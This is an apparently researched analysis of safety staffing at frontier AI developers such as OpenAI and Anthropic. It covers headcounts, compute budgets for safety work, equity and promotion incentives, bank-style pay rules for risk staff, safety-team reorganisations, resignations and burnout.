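Job advertisements give some indication of the mix of employees. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These aren't shares of current staff, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But the figures suggest that safety staff could become a smaller part of the workforce even while safety teams grow. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If OpenAI doubled in size and its safety staff grew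 from 200 to 300, their share of the workforce would fall by a quarter.

Safety headcounts depend at least as much on who is counted as on growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that OpenAI had employed about 30 such people and that about 16 remained in August 2024. The later figure of 200 almost certainly covers many more kinds of job, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate any growth.

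### Computing power as part of staffing

Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and even a large team can't do much without it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, cites Fortune's reporting that the team never received that much. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

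Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

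Anthropic more recently estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, by You's estimate. If half of this went on research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million. The 6% estimate covers a single week and comes from the company itself, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

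Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the disclosures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 4% on other research such as safety, and 4% on running the filters that block misuse. The company could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all computing, 6% of research computing, or, if it counts the filters, 8% of all computing. An auditor would need a fixed definition of that share before a promise like OpenAI's could protect a safety team's budget.

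### What equity and promotion reward

Like other employees of AI developers, safety staff usually receive part of their pay in shares. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers have commanded packages of up to $10 million, and shares can make up much of that. The shares' value depends on how well investors expect the company's models to sell.

A testing lead who owns $2 million in shares would lose $40,000 if a three-week delay lowered the share price by 2%, and $600,000 if a release led to a scandal that lowered it by 30%. She would be better off financially by waiting only if the chance of a scandal was above about 7%. Her shares give her a financial reason to prevent harm that would hurt the company, but not harm that falls only on others.

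The timing of share sales can make this worse. A small dip in the share price caused by a delay matters more to an employee who is about to sell than to one who plans to hold her shares for ten years. Private companies let employees sell at intervals, and current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and OpenAI is preparing to. Employees often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, and a tester who delays an important model during those months may reduce what she and her colleagues receive.

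Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to investors as saying that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's testers look for the same ability when they check whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A positive result could please shareholders but also bring external review and stronger safeguards, so it isn't obvious which way the testers' shares would bias them.

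The prospect of promotion may affect judgement more steadily than owning shares, because managers rate staff every year. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems reports to an executive who also runs research. Research leaders can see the value of a new training method fairly easily, but a tester's best work may have no visible result other than a launch that went well.

OpenAI has described a move out of safety work as a promotion of sorts. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry off the Preparedness team, which he had set up to test for catastrophic risks, and told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization" working on reasoning. Someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job did not appear nearly as prominent as his old one. Either description could discourage ambitious safety staff.

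### Pay rules for risk staff at banks

Banks have faced the same problem. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, agreed that banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee. European Union law similarly bases these employees' bonuses on meeting the aims of their own function. Banks must also hold back part of many senior employees' bonuses for several years, and can reduce or reclaim the money if serious misconduct is discovered.

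| Rule at banks | What an AI developer could do | What the main developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk staff's pay does not depend on the business they check | Tie no safety bonus to launches or revenue | No such rule |
| A board committee oversees the pay of the heads of risk and compliance | Have independent directors set the pay of the head of safety | No such rule |
| The bank holds back part of the bonus for years | Pay part of each bonus only after a model has been in use for some time | Shares that vest over time, whatever happens after a release |
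| The bank can reclaim a bonus after misconduct | Reclaim pay from anyone who hid or altered a finding | No such rule for safety findings |

The first rule would be less effective at an AI developer than at a bank. A compliance officer who checks a bank's traders can receive a bonus that ignores their profits, because the bank has many other businesses. Even if she holds the bank's shares, blocking one trade will seldom change their price much. At a company with one main line of products, the share price depends heavily on the models that safety staff check.

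A developer could avoid giving safety staff a stake in its share price by paying them in cash or in a fund that holds many companies' shares. But if its own shares then tripled, safety staff would miss a gain that their colleagues received, and some would ask to move to research. OpenAI instead offered equity on top of $555,000 a year when it advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025. Anthropic's published ban on financial interests covers its external reviewers but not its own assessors.

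### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year task. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Kokotajlo, a critic, gave that account some support when he told Goldman that some remaining members had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

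OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI divided the team among other groups and offered to support his independent work. He said he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish and the company's constraints had "become too much". The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that he was more frustrated than this explanation conveys, partly because he said he had already told executives most of what he thought they needed to do. It also acknowledges that he may have had few complaints.

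Preparedness lasted longer but kept losing its leaders. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry in July 2024 and left the post about eight months later to become what he called an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports the company's explanation that he was excited about other areas and had helped prepare the new version of the safety framework. OpenAI had also put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair serves for one year, and spread the testing and safeguards work across several teams. A former senior employee was more worried about Mądry's earlier replacement, and said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety job "who was empowered at all". The company later appointed Dylan Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, and removed him in July 2026.

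In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to Memorandum. Joshua Achiam had built the team in 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, and it had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects. OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, an anonymous blog post hostile to the company. The post claims that OpenAI repeatedly forms a safety team, cites it as proof of responsibility, and dissolves it when commercial pressure grows.

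OpenAI closed three teams and replaced two heads of a fourth in 21 months. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, and OpenAI's workforce more than doubled in the year before Brundage left. Any one of these changes could have been sensible, and much of the work probably continued elsewhere. But frequent change is itself harmful, because a new leader needs time to learn which promises the company has made and which executives will listen. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them, and who was responsible. Turnover makes this kind of role ambiguity harder to resolve, because the person who could have cleared it up may have just left.

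### The reasons people gave for leaving

Safety staff have also left other developers, giving a wide range of reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that people there often found it hard to "truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because it was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, where people confide their health and relationship problems. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* quotes both and notes that many others have not cited ethics directly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers the same resignations for a general audience.

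Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for a much broader reason, his concern that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract. Of these four people, only Sharma described a difficulty that sounds like role conflict in safety work itself, and he did so in very general terms.

Others changed employers but continued to work on safety. Leike left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic. John Schulman, who had led alignment at OpenAI, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024 but left six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up. Lilian Weng, another OpenAI safety leader, also joined Thinking Machines.

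OpenAI lost several more senior people in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes the departure of a top safety and policy executive as one of a series before the planned listing. Achiam, Johannes Heidecke, former Safety Advisory Group chair Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar had all left by early August. The chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. An anonymous source close to the company told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Such a source has an incentive to describe them that way, but the wider turnover does make it harder to conclude that the safety staff left for reasons related to safety.

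### What departures can and can't show

A resignation shows only that one person preferred to leave. When several people leave one team and independently describe the same problem, as some did at OpenAI in 2024, the problem is more likely to have existed. But those who write public letters are unlikely to be typical. People who stay because things are going well rarely announce it, and people who leave unhappy may keep quiet to protect friendships or job prospects. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also gave departing employees a large financial reason not to criticize the company.

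Outside counts can also miss new hires. Howie Lempel, who once listed changes in OpenAI's alignment staff, warned readers that he had recorded departures but had not tried to record new hires in the same way. A list like that will make a team appear to shrink even when it is growing.

Nobody appears to have published turnover rates for both safety staff and other researchers at the same developer. Leading researchers outside safety move often. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in one week of June 2026. It lists money, computing power and trust in a company's leaders among the things such researchers consider.

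The Obsolete Newsletter found that five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company in October 2024. On average, about a third left each year. At that rate, about seven of the 30 AGI safety staff in Kokotajlo's count would have left in eight months, but he counted 14 departures. The difference is only weak evidence of an unusual exodus in 2024, because many of the 29 authors worked on safety or policy themselves, some of them left together to found Anthropic, and Kokotajlo was counting from outside the company by then.

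A developer could use records it already has to find out whether researchers leave safety teams sooner than other teams. It would need each researcher's team, start date and leaving date, and could then compare people with similar experience. It should also count transfers, because Mądry and Candela both stopped doing safety work without leaving OpenAI.

### Who remains after objectors leave

Departures can change a team's judgement even if the company fills every post. In a team of 30, 15 people might ask for a delay when results were ambiguous and 15 might not. If 11 of the first group and three of the second left, only four of the remaining 16 would ask for a delay. The share would fall from half to a quarter without anyone changing their mind or any manager putting pressure on them.

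In a model the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described in 1987, people are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations choose people who fit, and those who fit badly leave, so the staff become more alike. Kokotajlo thinks that at OpenAI, the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view. If three of four objectors leave, the safety employee who remains may start to wonder whether she is wrong.

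Brundage thought staff could resist this. In his farewell message he told colleagues that people "almost always" overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, and that they had an obligation to speak up. He was senior and had spent six years at the company, so the downsides may have been smaller for him than they would be for a new tester. He also said the decision to leave was hard because OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission.

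The Obsolete Newsletter argues that a public resignation puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages safety-minded people from applying. Losing those applicants could matter a great deal if the company's leadership might change course, but matters little if it never will. An employee deciding whether to resign usually can't be sure which is true.

Competition for staff could partly make up for the loss of safety staff. Fortune argued in 2024 that Leike's move to Anthropic showed that a reputation for safety was becoming an advantage in hiring, which gives every developer a commercial reason to treat safety staff well. The effect depends on whether researchers can tell which company deserves that reputation. It also helps the company that hires the objectors more than the one they left, which may still be building equally dangerous models.

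### Strain and burnout

Research on other occupations links role conflict to burnout, so safety team jobs are probably stressful. Nobody seems to have surveyed burnout among people who test advanced AI models, so the evidence consists of interviews and individual accounts.

The best reporting is about AI ethics staff. In October 2022 Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having regular breakdowns after two years at the company and took medical leave. Others in similar jobs told Heikkilä that they felt undervalued and had little support. Their employers expected them to fix harms across a whole company, often in small teams that lacked the authority to make product managers cooperate.

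Dangerous-capability testers have clearer duties than ethics staff had, but they may have less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices remained "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. In December 2025 Altman advertised the Preparedness post and warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job".

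Some safety staff face additional strain because they believe their employer may be helping to cause a catastrophe. Coxon resolved this person-role conflict by resigning, but those who stay continue to experience it. A colleague who doesn't share the belief may do the same work for years with much less distress, which is another way strain can gradually change who is left to review a release.
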